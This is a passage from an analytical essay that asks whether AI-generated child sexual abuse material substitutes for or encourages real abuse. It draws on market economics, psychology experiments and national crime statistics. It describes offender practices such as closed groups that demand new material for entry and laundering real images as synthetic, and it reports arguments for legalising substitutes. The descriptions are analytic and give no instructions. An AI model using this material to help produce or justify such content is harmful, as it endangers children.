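Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 children a year become victims of newly recorded abuse, and that producers who depend on payment abuse 100 of them. If synthetic images halve those producers' earnings, and the producers abuse half as many children as a result, the total falls by 50, or 5%. If paid producers abused 600 of the children, the same halving would reduce the total by 30%. The commercial share of production therefore matters as much as the price.

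Payment causes abuse most directly when buyers order it live. Generators might also compete best here, because they give a buyer control over what he sees and leave no payment to a facilitator for police to trace. Some buyers could switch for those reasons, even though live abuse was already cheap. Others want a real child to respond to their instructions, and for them a synthetic image is a poor replacement. If earnings fell, some sellers would stop, but a household that relies on the income might sell more often to make up the loss.

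Producers can also be rewarded with status, and synthetic images may compete with real ones more effectively for this reward. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that skilled makers of AI CSAM gain reputations on dark web forums, and that other users have thanked one of them more than 3,000 times on a single forum. Someone who wants admiration can now get it without committing a contact offence. That could reduce the incentive to abuse a child for an audience, provided that the same people would otherwise have done so. If they would otherwise have made nothing, the praise has only attracted new producers.

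### New material as an entrance fee

Some closed groups admit only people who supply images members have not seen before. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has long described new material as a kind of currency among offenders. The requirement gives applicants an incentive to abuse a child even when no one pays them. It also protects the group, because police officers cannot abuse a child to gain entry, and a member who has contributed evidence of a crime has reason to stay silent.

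Generative AI makes it cheap to produce new images. If a group that requires new abuse images for entry accepts synthetic ones, applicants no longer need access to a child, and the incentive for fresh abuse weakens. The requirement then protects the group less, because outsiders can meet it too. German legislators relied on outsiders being able to do so in 2020, before the current generators existed, when they allowed investigators, with a court's approval, to use wholly computer-generated images to enter such groups.

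Secretive groups that require new material as a test of trust therefore have a reason not to accept synthetic images. If members can still recognise synthetic images, the requirement remains an incentive to abuse children. If they cannot, organisers might abandon the requirement, rely on personal introductions or look for stronger proof that abuse took place. Seeking stronger proof would be the worst of these for children, because it would reward abuse more directly than the old requirement did. Synthetic images thus weaken the incentive in groups that want novelty, but may preserve or strengthen it in groups that use new material to test trust.

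### The comparison with rhino horn and ivory

Conservationists have argued for years over a similar proposal, which is to reduce rhino poaching by selling artificial horn. Buyers in parts of Asia want rhino horn as medicine or as a sign of wealth. In the 2010s the American start-up Pembient proposed making horn in a laboratory, and in 2019 researchers in Britain and China made a convincing imitation from horsehair. Supporters hoped that cheap imitations would make poaching unprofitable, while opponents feared that the imitations would attract new buyers and help smugglers pass off real horn as artificial.

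The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains how imitations can ruin the market for a genuine product. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay only the average value of what is on sale. Suppose buyers value a gram of real rhino horn at $60 and a gram of imitation at $5, and a poacher needs at least $20 a gram to cover costs and risk. If three-quarters of the horn on sale is imitation, buyers will pay a quarter of $60 plus three-quarters of $5, or $18.75, which is too little to make poaching worthwhile.

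This result is fragile, as small changes to the example show.

| Market for horn (invented figures) | Price a poacher gets | Price a poacher needs | Does poaching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitations | $60 | $20 | Yes |
| Three-quarters imitation, buyers cannot tell | $18.75 | $20 | No |
| Three-quarters imitation, buyers can tell and still prefer real horn | $60 | $20 | Yes |
| Buyers cannot tell, and legal imitations give smugglers cover | $18.75 | $12 | Yes |
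| Buyers cannot tell, and wider demand raises the value of real horn to $90 | $26.25 | $20 | Yes |

An imitation therefore reduces poaching most reliably when it deceives buyers but not customs officers. An openly labelled imitation can also work, but only if buyers come to see it as good enough. Frederick Chen's *The Economics of Synthetic Rhino Horns* (2017) found in a formal model that the effect depends on how closely the synthetic product substitutes for wild horn and how much its makers compete. A single maker would keep the price high and leave more of the market to poachers. AI CSAM meets the competition condition unusually well, since many users can generate it for almost nothing.

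Evidence from the ivory trade supports both sides of this question. Carvers can use mammoth ivory in place of elephant ivory, and it is legal in most countries because mammoths are extinct. Farah and Boyce, in *Elephants and Mammoths* (2019), estimated that Russian mammoth ivory exports had reduced elephant poaching. Hsiang and Sekar (2016) studied the 2008 legal sale of stockpiled elephant ivory to China and Japan. They estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about two-thirds after the sale was announced, and suggested that legal sales had widened demand and made smuggled ivory easier to hide. Other researchers dispute that estimate, partly because demand in China was growing for other reasons.

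An offender could launder a photograph of real abuse by claiming that it is synthetic. Prosecutors in *Anderegg* argued that protecting possession of synthetic images at home might shield people who hold real ones in this way. The Internet Watch Foundation has also seen offenders discuss using AI to disguise records of real abuse. The claim would help an offender most where possessing synthetic images is lawful. It would help less in Britain, where synthetic images are also illegal, but it could still delay the search for a child.

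The comparison with rhino horn fails in several ways, most of which make displacement less likely for CSAM. Buyers use up horn, so each new customer requires more of it, whereas people can copy an abuse image without limit. Older images already circulate free, which leaves little price to undercut except for new or custom material. Poachers hunt to sell the horn, while many abusers want the abuse itself. Horn buyers are very unlikely to start hunting rhinos, but CSAM viewers may have access to a child. Imitation horn involves no rhino, whereas AI CSAM often draws on images of real children.

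Conservationists can also count carcasses, so they would see a fall in poaching within a year or two. A similar test of displacement would take much longer for child abuse, which often stays hidden for decades.

### Known markets in 2025 and 2026

AI CSAM does not appear to circulate mainly through open sale. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, makers on dark web forums generally share their work with followers rather than selling it openly. Offenders there also exchange custom models, image collections and advice. The foundation says that people skilled enough to produce high-quality material are still in demand, although the tools are becoming easier to use. It has also found AI CSAM on mainstream commercial platforms and, since June 2025, on chatbot services, some of which advertise image generation alongside simulated sexual conversation with a child.

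Police have uncovered some direct sales. In February 2025 Europol announced at least 25 arrests in an operation against an online platform whose Danish operator made AI CSAM and charged users a token payment to see it. In 2024 a British court jailed a man from Bolton for 18 years for offences that included encouraging the rape of a child and turning photographs of real children into abuse images. Customers supplied the photographs and paid him about £5,000 over 18 months. They often wanted images of children they knew, which a seller of existing CSAM could not have provided. These cases show that people will pay for synthetic images, but not that the buyers spent less on real ones.

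Real and synthetic material also appear together, and each can increase the value of the other. The Internet Watch Foundation describes offenders using AI to improve the quality of older recordings, which makes them more desirable and spreads them further. Other offenders remake existing videos in synthetic form. AI tools can therefore renew demand for old records of abuse, whereas the Court in *Ashcroft* treated virtual images as a competitor to real ones. This renewed demand harms the children in those records even if nobody commits a new contact offence to meet it.

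There is no sign so far that less new CSAM of real abuse is being made. The Internet Watch Foundation reported record levels of abuse imagery for 2025, and AI-generated items were still a small share of what its analysts handled. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, states that AI CSAM is not "a diversion from other forms of abuse imagery or contact abuse". The totals are consistent with that view, but they are a poor guide to how much new material is being made because they count images that analysts found and assessed during the year, many of which may be much older.

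Misclassification could also hide a fall in the production of real images, because the foundation's analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or embedded data indicates this. If real production fell while unrecognised synthetic images increased, the count of apparently real images might not change. The number of children who appear in newly recorded abuse each year would be a better measure, but police can count only the children they identify, and they identify more when they assign more staff to the work. Even if a fall were measured reliably, attributing it to generative AI would require a comparison with what would have happened without the technology, since changes in policing, online platforms and children's use of cameras also affect production.

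## Catharsis and normalisation in psychological theory and laboratory experiments

Viewing abuse images could make a contact offence more or less attractive to the viewer. Psychologists have studied similar questions about violent films and adult pornography since the 1960s. Their experiments are evidence against the simplest form of catharsis, but they provide much less evidence about people with a sexual interest in children, few of whom took part.

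### The safety valve

Catharsis is the Greek word for cleansing, which Aristotle used to describe the effect of tragedy on its audience. Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud borrowed it in the 1890s for a treatment in which patients sought relief by expressing buried emotions. According to *The Research Base on the Impact of Exposure to Sexually Explicit Material*, a review by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, psychoanalytic theory holds that sex and aggression are the two major drives and that each must find some release, which fantasy can provide.

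Under catharsis theory, viewing AI CSAM, usually while masturbating, would release the sexual urge. Short-term relief is plausible because arousal falls after orgasm. But the theory also depends on the urge returning no stronger than before, however often the person repeats the cycle, which is more doubtful.

Researchers have tested catharsis most thoroughly for anger. In a 2002 experiment, the psychologist Brad Bushman gave 600 American students insulting comments on their essays, supposedly from another student. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly. Afterwards they could punish the critic with blasts of loud noise. Those who had thought about the critic while hitting the bag were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. In 2024, Kjærvik and Bushman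 combined 154 studies and found that calming activities reduced anger, whereas activities that raise the heart rate did not, on average.

Watching violence does not seem to reduce aggression either. The National Academies describe an experiment in which students who had watched violent films for four days became more willing to damage another person's chances of getting a job.

Anger is an imperfect model for sexual desire, because hitting a bag does not end in orgasm. Still, the most aggressive students in Bushman's experiment were those who hit the bag while thinking about the person who had angered them. Someone who masturbates to abuse images also combines physical release with mental rehearsal, and the rehearsal could do harm even if the release brings real relief.

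### Moen and Sterri's argument

The modern case for synthetic material does not depend on Freud's account of drives. In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*, Moen and Sterri (2018) start from the premise that people do not choose a sexual interest in children, so merely having one is neither moral nor immoral. They argue that acting on it with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm. In their view, computer-generated images, dolls and robots do not directly expose any child to that risk, so anyone who condemns their use needs another reason.

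One possible objection is that simulating child abuse is disrespectful. The philosopher John Danaher argued that people who do so show either a bad character or a troubling moral insensitivity. Moen and Sterri accept that this may be true of someone who does it for fun, but they reply that a person who uses a substitute to avoid abusing children is showing concern for them.

Another possible objection is that simulated abuse might trigger real abuse. Moen and Sterri cite a survey in which 84% of respondents, mostly men attracted to boys, called such material a useful substitute for sexual contact. They also cite a six-year study of people charged with possessing CSAM, and Diamond's crime statistics. They quote the psychologist James Cantor, who observed in his clinical work that men offend when they feel most desperate. They conclude that access to substitutes would probably reduce abuse,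 and that using them can therefore be permissible. They argue that governments should legalise substitutes in some form and experiment with regulation, perhaps by supplying people who register with a psychiatrist, but worry that even this rule might be too strict because many people would be afraid to register.

Moen and Sterri's moral reasoning is stronger than their evidence. None of the studies concerned synthetic material, and they acknowledge that people may misremember or misunderstand their own behaviour. They say they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but a footnote to that sentence cites Norwegian research linking faster internet access to more sexual crime, including crime against children. Their premise that no real child is involved is also false for much AI CSAM.

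### Where images enter the Motivation-Facilitation Model

Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model helps clarify what the two sides disagree about by separating motives for offending from the conditions that let someone act on them. Motives can include a sexual interest in children and an unusually strong sex drive. Some of the conditions, called facilitators, weaken self-control, and these can be lasting traits such as impulsiveness or passing states such as distress. Other conditions are situational, such as access to a child. A man with a strong sexual interest in children may therefore never offend if he has good self-control, while an impulsive man may abuse a child he has access to even if he has little such interest.

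Catharsis would weaken the motive, at least for a while. Cantor's observation suggests that an outlet could help in a different way, by making someone less desperate, which would remove a facilitator even if the motive stayed the same.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect AI CSAM to do harm at two points in the model. As a facilitator, it could make abuse seem normal and reinforce sexual scripts, which are learned expectations about how sexual encounters unfold. It is also a situational factor, because it is private, easy to access and made to order.

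The model is consistent with all of these effects but does not predict the size of any of them, or whether their total is positive or negative. Estimating these requires evidence about each mechanism.

### Learned arousal

Conditioning is learning by association. If someone repeatedly becomes aroused while looking at a particular kind of image, that kind of image may come to arouse him by itself. In an experiment that Malamuth and Huppin review, Plaud and Martini (1999) repeatedly showed young men a neutral stimulus together with sexually arousing material in three sessions over three weeks. By the end, the neutral stimulus produced measurable arousal.

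Conditioning of this kind may be weaker outside the laboratory. Over several weeks, Ceniti and Malamuth (1984) gave men commercially available books and films depicting sex without consent, and found no significant change in what aroused them. Malamuth and Huppin add that patterns of arousal are largely settled before the age of 18. If so, conditioning is a greater concern for adolescents than for adults, but it would be unethical to run the experiment on adolescents.

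Russell and Purcell, in *Exposure to Pornography as a Cause of Child Sexual Victimization*, argue that CSAM can create a sexual interest in children where none existed. They cite a survey of 193 male students in which 21% admitted some attraction to small children. The survey does not show that images caused this attraction, but it suggests that such attraction is more common than clinical diagnoses imply, which matters for estimating how many people cheap AI CSAM might attract.

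### Boredom and the search for novelty

People also get used to sexual material, which the early advocates of catharsis welcomed. In an experiment that influenced the American Commission on Obscenity and Pornography of 1970, Howard, Reifler and Liptzin exposed 23 male students to pornography for 90 minutes a day over 15 days. Their interest in it declined markedly. Russell and Purcell object that the students had only a limited selection and may simply have become bored with it.

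Zillmann and Bryant (1986) tested how repeated exposure to ordinary pornography affects what people choose to watch. They recruited 160 students and other adults and showed some of them an hour of it a week for six weeks, while the rest watched films without sex or violence. Two weeks later, they left each person alone with a range of videos. Those who had watched the pornography showed little interest in more of the same and tended to choose videos of less common practices, such as bondage and sadomasochism.

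This is good evidence that people can lose interest in one kind of sexual material without losing interest in all of it. It is weaker evidence of the kind of escalation that endangers children, because the participants moved only from one legal video to another, and curiosity about unfamiliar tapes could explain some of their choices. *Does Deviant Pornography Use Follow A Guttman-Like Progression?*, a study of whether people move from adult to illegal pornography, notes that few researchers had examined the question quantitatively. The National Academies point out that habituation can also end in a loss of interest, and that it wears off after a break.

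The students in the earlier experiment got bored because they had a limited choice of material. Image generators remove that limit. A user can keep producing something new, so he may use more of the material and make it more extreme, but he also has less need to look for novelty in real CSAM. Habituation therefore predicts heavier use of synthetic images more clearly than it predicts contact offences.

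Christensen, Moritz and Pearson (2021), in *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*, apply theories about users of real CSAM to virtual material. They argue that it can become "a progressive addiction", with tolerance pushing users towards more extreme or real images. They suggest that people who start with virtual material and go on to abuse children might be more desensitised than those who started by abusing children, because virtual material can depict things that no recording does. They also state that virtual material does not prevent future offending, which is a firmer claim than theory alone can justify. The paper is theoretical and was published before the current image generators.

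### Excuses and company

Bartels and Merdian (2016), cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, found that people who use CSAM tend to play down the harm it does rather than openly endorse abuse. Synthetic images make this easier because a user can tell himself that there is no victim. Ó Ciardha and colleagues fear that this excuse will weaken the restraint of people who have so far held back for moral reasons, although they concede that evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending is "scant".

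A man who thinks synthetic images are acceptable because no child was hurt is still relying on the idea that hurting children is wrong. His reasoning excuses using AI CSAM but not committing a contact offence. It would raise the risk of contact offending only if it grew into a more general belief that sexual contact does children little harm. Other users could encourage that change.

The psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory holds that people learn how to behave partly by watching what happens to others, and may drop an inhibition when they see someone break a rule without suffering for it. Bandura distinguished learning a behaviour from performing it, and held that performance requires some reward or encouragement. An online group can provide this through peer approval. Elliott and Beech (2009) described how such groups offer users of CSAM validation and justification.

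Approval can only influence people who are exposed to it. Someone who generates images alone on his own computer may have less contact with other offenders than if he had to obtain CSAM from them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe both solitary use and use within groups that approve of it, and the risks of the two probably differ. Private generation could reduce normalisation for anyone it keeps out of such groups, although many will meet those groups while learning to make the images.

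### Experiments with legal pornography

*The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions* (Paul and Linz, 2008) is the laboratory study closest to AI CSAM. Participants saw legal pornography featuring only adult women, who appeared to be under 18 in the material shown to some participants and looked like adults in the material shown to others. Participants then saw neutral, non-sexual pictures of girls and had to recognise words as quickly as possible. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its subject to mind.

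Participants who had seen the youthful-looking women recognised sexual words faster after the pictures of girls. The older the women they had seen looked, the longer they took. The pornography had apparently strengthened a mental association between girls and sex, at least for a short time. Paul and Linz had also predicted that these participants would think such pornography more common and popular, but their estimates were lower than those of the other participants. According to Malamuth's (2018) review of research on pornography and sexual aggression, *"Adding fuel to the fire"?*, the experiment also did not support the idea that exposure makes people more accepting of CSAM or of sex between adults and children.

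Many more experiments have examined pornography and aggression against women. Malamuth reports a meta-analysis that combined the results of 16 experiments with 2,248 participants. Pornography increased agreement with attitudes that excuse sexual aggression, and in the eight studies that allowed a comparison, material depicting sex without consent had the larger effect.

Another meta-analysis of 33 studies with 2,040 participants looked at behaviour, such as how readily people gave electric shocks to a woman secretly working with the researchers. Exposure to pictures of nudity alone reduced aggression, so sexual material can sometimes have a calming effect. But exposure to depictions of sexual activity, which have much more in common with AI CSAM, increased aggression.

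Critics doubted that giving shocks in a laboratory was a good measure of aggression, partly because participants often had no peaceful alternative. Fisher and Grenier (1994) provided one and reported a result that contradicted the earlier studies, but Malamuth considers their methods extremely inadequate. Yang and Youn (2012) also gave participants a choice, in a better-controlled experiment, and found, like the earlier studies, that pornography increased men's aggression towards women.

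### Men already at risk

Average effects like these may come from a minority of participants. In Malamuth's Confluence Model, sexual aggression arises from several risk factors acting together, above all hostility towards women and a preference for impersonal sex. In this model, pornography is a secondary factor that makes a substantial difference only to men whose other characteristics already put them at high risk.

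In an experiment, Hald, Malamuth and Lange (2013) exposed young Danish adults to pornography and found that it increased men's acceptance of violence against women only among those who scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and consideration for others.

In 2000, Malamuth and two colleagues published a survey of 1,713 American men in higher education. They grouped the men by how often they used pornography and by other risk factors, and scored the sexual aggression each man reported.

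| Risk from other factors | Pornography use | Number of men | Average aggression score (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very frequent | 27 | Over 8 |
| High | Somewhat frequent | 61 | About 2.5 |
| High | Seldom | 119 | About 2.5 |
| Moderate | Very frequent | 31 | Close to 3 |
| Moderate | Somewhat frequent | 176 | About 2.5 |

Virtually all of the 27 men in the top row reported having committed rape. Malamuth estimates from the survey that pornography might raise the overall rate of sexual assault by about 1%, if nothing else changed. However, the survey was done before the internet was widely used, and it asked about magazines. Among high-risk men, those who used pornography somewhat frequently were no more aggressive than those who seldom used it, though one would expect them to be if each additional hour did a little more harm. The 27 may also have had more severe risk factors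 than the other high-risk men, and their heavy use of pornography may have been another symptom.

Research on convicted offenders is similarly ambiguous. Malamuth and Huppin describe a study by Drew Kingston and colleagues, who followed 584 sexual offenders, 500 of whom had abused children, for up to 15 years after their release. Among frequent users of pornography, 39% reoffended, compared with 16% of infrequent users. Pornography use also helped predict violent reoffending, including sexual violence, after the researchers allowed for previous convictions and other factors. Frequent use is therefore a warning sign in this group, whether or not it causes reoffending.

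To extend these findings to CSAM, Malamuth argues that it is a form of non-consenting pornography, since a child cannot consent, and cites a study by Anthony Bogaert (2001) in which similar traits predicted male students' preferences for CSAM and for other non-consenting pornography. Malamuth and Huppin expect an image to have more influence the more closely it resembles the offence. They add that knowing an image is computer-generated might make it less stimulating.

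If the Confluence Model holds for AI CSAM, it weakens the case for harm reduction, because the people most likely to be harmed by the material would be among those it is supposed to help. The model gives less cause for concern about low-risk people who try AI CSAM out of curiosity. But it groups people by their general tendency towards sexual aggression, and many people with a sexual interest in children are neither hostile nor impulsive. No experiment has tested how such people respond.

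### What experiments cannot test

Malamuth describes an experiment that would settle whether pornography in general increases or reduces sexual aggression. Researchers would randomly assign boys to see different kinds of pornography, or none, throughout their formative years and then record their sexual aggression as adults, but no ethics committee would allow this.

Researchers test whether exposure changes attitudes, arousal or fantasies, then whether those predict aggression in ordinary life. The combined effect can be much smaller than the effect at either step. For example, if exposure raises acceptance of abuse by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, and each standard deviation of acceptance raises offending by 0.2 standard deviations, then exposure raises offending by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 standard deviations. Few studies could detect an effect that small. If acceptance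 accompanies offending but does not cause it, exposure has no effect on offending through acceptance, even if both steps produce statistically significant results.

Another difficulty is that most participants are university students, most of whom have little or no sexual interest in children. An experiment on them cannot detect catharsis, because they have no such urge to discharge, and it may also miss harm that occurs only in predisposed people.

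The studies also cover short periods. The National Academies note that normal arousal responses tend to return within 24 hours, and that even the "long-term" studies of attitudes followed people for only a few weeks. Laboratory work can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how years of private use affect someone already tempted to offend.

### The case against harm reduction

Ó Ciardha and colleagues base their case on more than laboratory findings. They identify seven kinds of harm, most of which do not depend on whether users escalate. These include sexual images of real children, blackmail, the victimisation of classmates and the diversion of police time. Even if catharsis were real, its benefits would have to outweigh all these harms.

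Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two routes into offending. Some people who use legal pornography compulsively may develop a tolerance and move on to synthetic abuse images, which are easy to obtain through loosely moderated services. Others, who have so far resisted a sexual interest in children, may see AI CSAM as a safe outlet, but using it may gradually weaken their resolve. They also cite an Internet Watch Foundation report that some offenders discussed sharing AI images with non-offenders as a deliberate "gateway" to real CSAM. These discussions show what those offenders hoped for but don't establish whether sharing the images had that effect.

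They argue that people who believe AI CSAM is harmless overlook how many kinds of harm it causes and judge it only by comparison with physical abuse, which makes almost anything look minor. The second point is a fair warning against complacency, but asking whether AI CSAM substitutes for physical abuse requires comparing the two.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the risks appear to substantially outweigh any speculative benefit. They say the case for action rests on "well-established mechanisms", not on speculation about where AI CSAM might lead. That is right for images of real children and for blackmail, but too strong for escalation and normalisation, because their discussion mostly describes what AI CSAM may or could do, and relies partly on reports by charities and industry and on studies of other material.

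### The burden of proof

Because the evidence is so thin, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues regard the claim that AI CSAM is harmless, or less harmful than other CSAM, as extraordinary, and therefore demand extraordinary evidence for it. Mistakes could seriously harm children, and the tools are hard to withdraw once people have them. Similarly, a doctor proposing a new treatment would have to show that it worked before offering it to patients.

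Moen and Sterri argue that if an activity involves no victim, those who want to condemn it must show that it leads to harm, and that without convincing arguments it may be permissible. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court similarly required "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse before the government could ban virtual images on the ground that they encourage it. Malamuth and Huppin treat this as a call for better research. Based on their own review, they favour special restrictions for convicted sex offenders, for whom the evidence of risk is strongest.

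Each position suits a different decision. A state that imprisons someone for an image involving no real child should have evidence of harm, or a justification that does not depend on the viewer's later behaviour. A clinic that wants to give patients such material should have evidence of benefit. A forecast of how AI CSAM will affect contact offending should not assume either position is correct without evidence.

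Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave open the possibility of research on controlled material, which would have to meet the clinical standard. They don't decide whether the material should serve sexual needs at all or instead address needs for closeness and relationships. Meeting the standard would take supervised trials, which are very hard to run in a country that bans all sexual images of children, however unrealistic. Supporters of the idea in such a country may have no lawful way to collect the evidence demanded of them.

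## National crime rates after pornography was legalised

Researchers have compared police records from before and after several countries legalised pornography. People who argue that pornography can substitute for offending cite these comparisons more than any other evidence. Sexual offences generally did not surge, and in some countries reported offences against children fell. The studies mostly concern adult pornography, although possessing CSAM was also legal in Denmark, Japan and the Czech Republic for part of the periods studied.

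### Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States

The Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky began this line of research when Denmark became the first of these countries to legalise pornography. *The Politics of Pornography Research* (Kutchinsky, 1992) summarises two decades of results. In Copenhagen, six categories of sex crime fell sharply between 1959 and 1969. Kutchinsky suspected that people had become more tolerant and had stopped reporting minor offences. Reduced reporting explained every fall except those in peeping and in physical sexual offences against children.

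That exception is his most relevant finding for AI CSAM. However, Denmark did not legalise all pornography until 1969. The fall happened while the material was spreading but still partly illegal, so the legal change itself cannot have caused it.

Kutchinsky later compared trends in rape with trends in other violence.

| Country | Recorded rape | Recorded non-sexual violence |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1964–84 | Up about 50–60% | Up 165% |
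| Sweden, 1964–89 | Up 115% | Up 261% |
| West Germany | Steady 1959–83, then down 27% by 1989 | Up 79% from 1971 to 1982, then down |
| United States | Steady after 1980 | Still rising after 1980 |

The Danish and Swedish increases began several years after legalisation. Kutchinsky thinks that greater willingness to report explains much of the Swedish increase, because all of it after 1975 was in completed rapes indoors. These include rapes by partners and dates, and victims often don't report them to the police. In West Germany, the types of rape that victims are most likely to report fell most. Between 1971 and 1989, rapes by strangers fell by 38% and group rapes by 57%. In a United States survey that asks people about crimes against them, rape was 35% lower in 1988 than in 1974.

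Kutchinsky's main opponent, John Court, had argued that liberal pornography laws led to more rape, and gave figures in which the rate in Copenhagen nearly doubled between 1964 and 1974, to 16.32 per 100,000 people. Kutchinsky checked the official statistics and found that the rate had fallen slightly, from 8.88 to 8.51.

In *Pornography, "Serious Rape," and Statistics* (1992), the legal scholar Steven Childress argues that Kutchinsky may have the stronger case but has not settled the question. He objects that Kutchinsky picked countries where pornography was plentiful, measured its availability rather than its use, and could not separate its effect from the general loosening of attitudes in the 1960s and 1970s. He also objects to treating rape by strangers as the serious kind. If pornography encourages men to coerce women they know, the effect would appear in the same categories where Kutchinsky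 attributes increases to better reporting.

### Japan

Diamond and Uchiyama (1999), in *Pornography, Rape, and Sex Crimes in Japan*, studied Japan from 1972 to 1995, when pornography became far more plentiful. Recorded rapes fell 68%, from 4,677 to 1,500, and juveniles committed far fewer of them. Sexual assaults short of rape fell much less, from 3,139 in 1972 to just under 3,000 a year between 1975 and 1990.

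Over the same period, murders in Japan fell by about 40% and non-sexual assaults by about 60%. Violence in general was falling, and the same causes could account for most of the fall in rape. Diamond and Uchiyama accept that various social factors may have contributed.

Japanese police records are also a poor measure of how much rape occurs. Johnson (2024), in *Is rape a crime in Japan?*, estimates that 5–10% of victims report the crime and that police record half or fewer of those reports, so at most 50 of every 1,000 rapes enter the statistics. When so few are recorded, a small change in how victims or police behave can change the figures a lot. If police recorded 40 of every 1,000 rapes in one year and 20 in a later one, recorded rape would halve even if the real number stayed the same. Johnson's estimates are recent and do not establish that recording became less complete between 1972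 and 1995. Under-recording is probably at least as bad for child sexual abuse.

### The Czech Republic after 1989

The study closest to the question of AI CSAM is *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, by Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011). Communist Czechoslovakia banned pornography so strictly that courts punished people over nude pictures. The regime fell in late 1989, and pornography became widely available within about a year. Possessing CSAM was legal until October 2007. The researchers compared the interior ministry's crime figures for about 15 years under the ban with those for the 18 years after it ended.

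Czech reports of child sexual abuse dropped sharply right after 1989, climbed to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. On average they were significantly lower than under the ban on pornography. Reported rape rose briefly and then returned to its earlier level of roughly 500 to 750 cases a year, even though the legal definition became wider in 2000. Indecent exposure and peeping declined. Murder, assault and robbery rose significantly, so Czechs had not simply stopped reporting crime.

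Diamond and his co-authors conclude that pornography, including CSAM, can substitute for sexual offences. They oppose using real children to make it, but suggest that artificial material might have the same protective effect. Supporters of synthetic material would most like to rely on this inference, but the data do not support it well.

Reported child sexual abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for reasons the researchers could not identify. When a figure is falling steadily, its average is lower after any given date than before it. Suppose reports start at 2,000 a year and fall by 20 every year for 33 years. The average is 1,860 over the first 15 years and 1,530 over the last 18, a drop of 18%, even though the trend never changed. A sounder test is whether reported abuse fell faster after 1989 than the earlier trend predicted.

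The study also found a correlation of −0.79 between the number of Czech men aged 15 to 64, which grew during the period, and reported child sexual abuse (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This doesn't show that having more men makes children safer, because two figures that each rise or fall steadily over several decades will usually correlate, whether or not one affects the other.

The end of the dictatorship also changed how people dealt with the police and how the police dealt with sexual offences. The researchers argue that new victim-support organisations and specially trained officers should have brought more offences to light, which would make a fall in reports stronger evidence that offending fell. This argument is reasonable for the later years but less convincing for the sudden drop straight after 1989, when those services were only beginning and the police were in upheaval.

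The researchers attribute the increase in the 1990s to a campaign against child prostitution, and suggest that false accusations in divorce and custody disputes also inflated the numbers. Both explanations may be right, but if police priorities and family disputes could raise the figures for several years, similar changes could also have lowered them.

Nobody measured how much pornography people used. The best available indicator was the sales of the leading publisher of pornographic magazines, which grew rapidly from 1990 and passed 4 million copies in 1995. Reported child sexual abuse reached one of its peaks that year. If pornography use were the main influence on abuse, reports should have fallen as sales grew. Sales of adult magazines are also a poor guide to the supply of CSAM, which the study did not measure.

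Even if Diamond and his co-authors are right about legalising pornography, their findings might still be almost no evidence about AI CSAM. They cite research by Weiss suggesting that many Czech abusers had no particular sexual interest in children and had turned to a child in place of an adult. For these men, adult pornography would be the obvious substitute, and synthetic images of children would add little.

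It also lacks a control group, such as a similar country that left communism at the same time but kept its ban on pornography. Some later studies of internet access have a control group.

### When governments banned possession

If CSAM substitutes for contact offences, those offences should rise when it is banned. Diamond and his co-authors recognised this and proposed studying Czech crime figures for five to ten years after the 2007 ban. Denmark, Sweden and Germany had already banned possession during the 1990s. According to Women's eNews' *Japan Criticized for Ignoring Child Sex Abuse, Exploitation* (2016), Japan passed its first law against the sexual exploitation of children in 1999 and banned possession in 2014, with exceptions for comics, animation and computer graphics.

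This test is hard to apply because a ban does not necessarily make the material scarcer. The share of Czech households with internet access rose from under 6% in 2001 to about 30% in 2007 and kept growing, so CSAM may have become easier to find even as possessing it became a crime. Crime definitions also changed. The Czech Republic adopted a new criminal code in 2010, and Japan widened its definition of rape in 2017 and raised the age of consent from 13 to 16 in 2023. A change in recorded offences after these reforms would not be good evidence for or against substitution. In Japan, drawn and computer-generated material remained legal, so anyone who had relied on photographs had a lawful alternative.

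The US Congress made it a federal crime to possess CSAM in 1990, the year of *Osborne v. Ohio*, and confirmed child sexual abuse began a long decline about two years later. By the Czech study's reasoning, this would suggest that banning CSAM protects children. The American comparison is no more reliable than the Czech one, but anyone who accepts only one of them needs a reason for rejecting the other.

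### The American decline in child sexual abuse

The American figures count substantiated cases of sexual abuse, in which a child protection agency investigated and decided that abuse had probably occurred. *Explanations for the Decline in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (Finkelhor and Jones, 2004) estimates that these cases fell 40%, from about 149,800 in 1992 to 89,400 in 2000. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) puts the fall since 1993 at 70%. Most of the fall probably came early, since a study described in Mass General Brigham's *Child Abuse and Neglect Rates in the U.S. Are Dropping* found that confirmed cases of every form of maltreatment except sexual abuse declined between 2012 and 2023.

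Finkelhor and Jones used detailed records from four states to test whether agencies had become stricter about which cases they confirmed, along with several other explanations. If agencies had begun to reject doubtful cases, those cases should have fallen most. In Pennsylvania, however, cases with medical evidence or a confession fell at least as much as weaker ones. Oregon's count fell by 60%, much of it in a single year when the state changed its procedures, but most states had gradual declines that such a change would not explain.

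Surveys of young people, which do not depend on agencies, also showed a fall. In the national crime survey, sexual assaults on 12- to 17-year-olds fell by 56% between 1993 and 2000. In Minnesota, the share of pupils who reported sexual abuse fell by 22% between 1992 and 2001. Finkelhor and Jones conclude that at least part of the decline was real.

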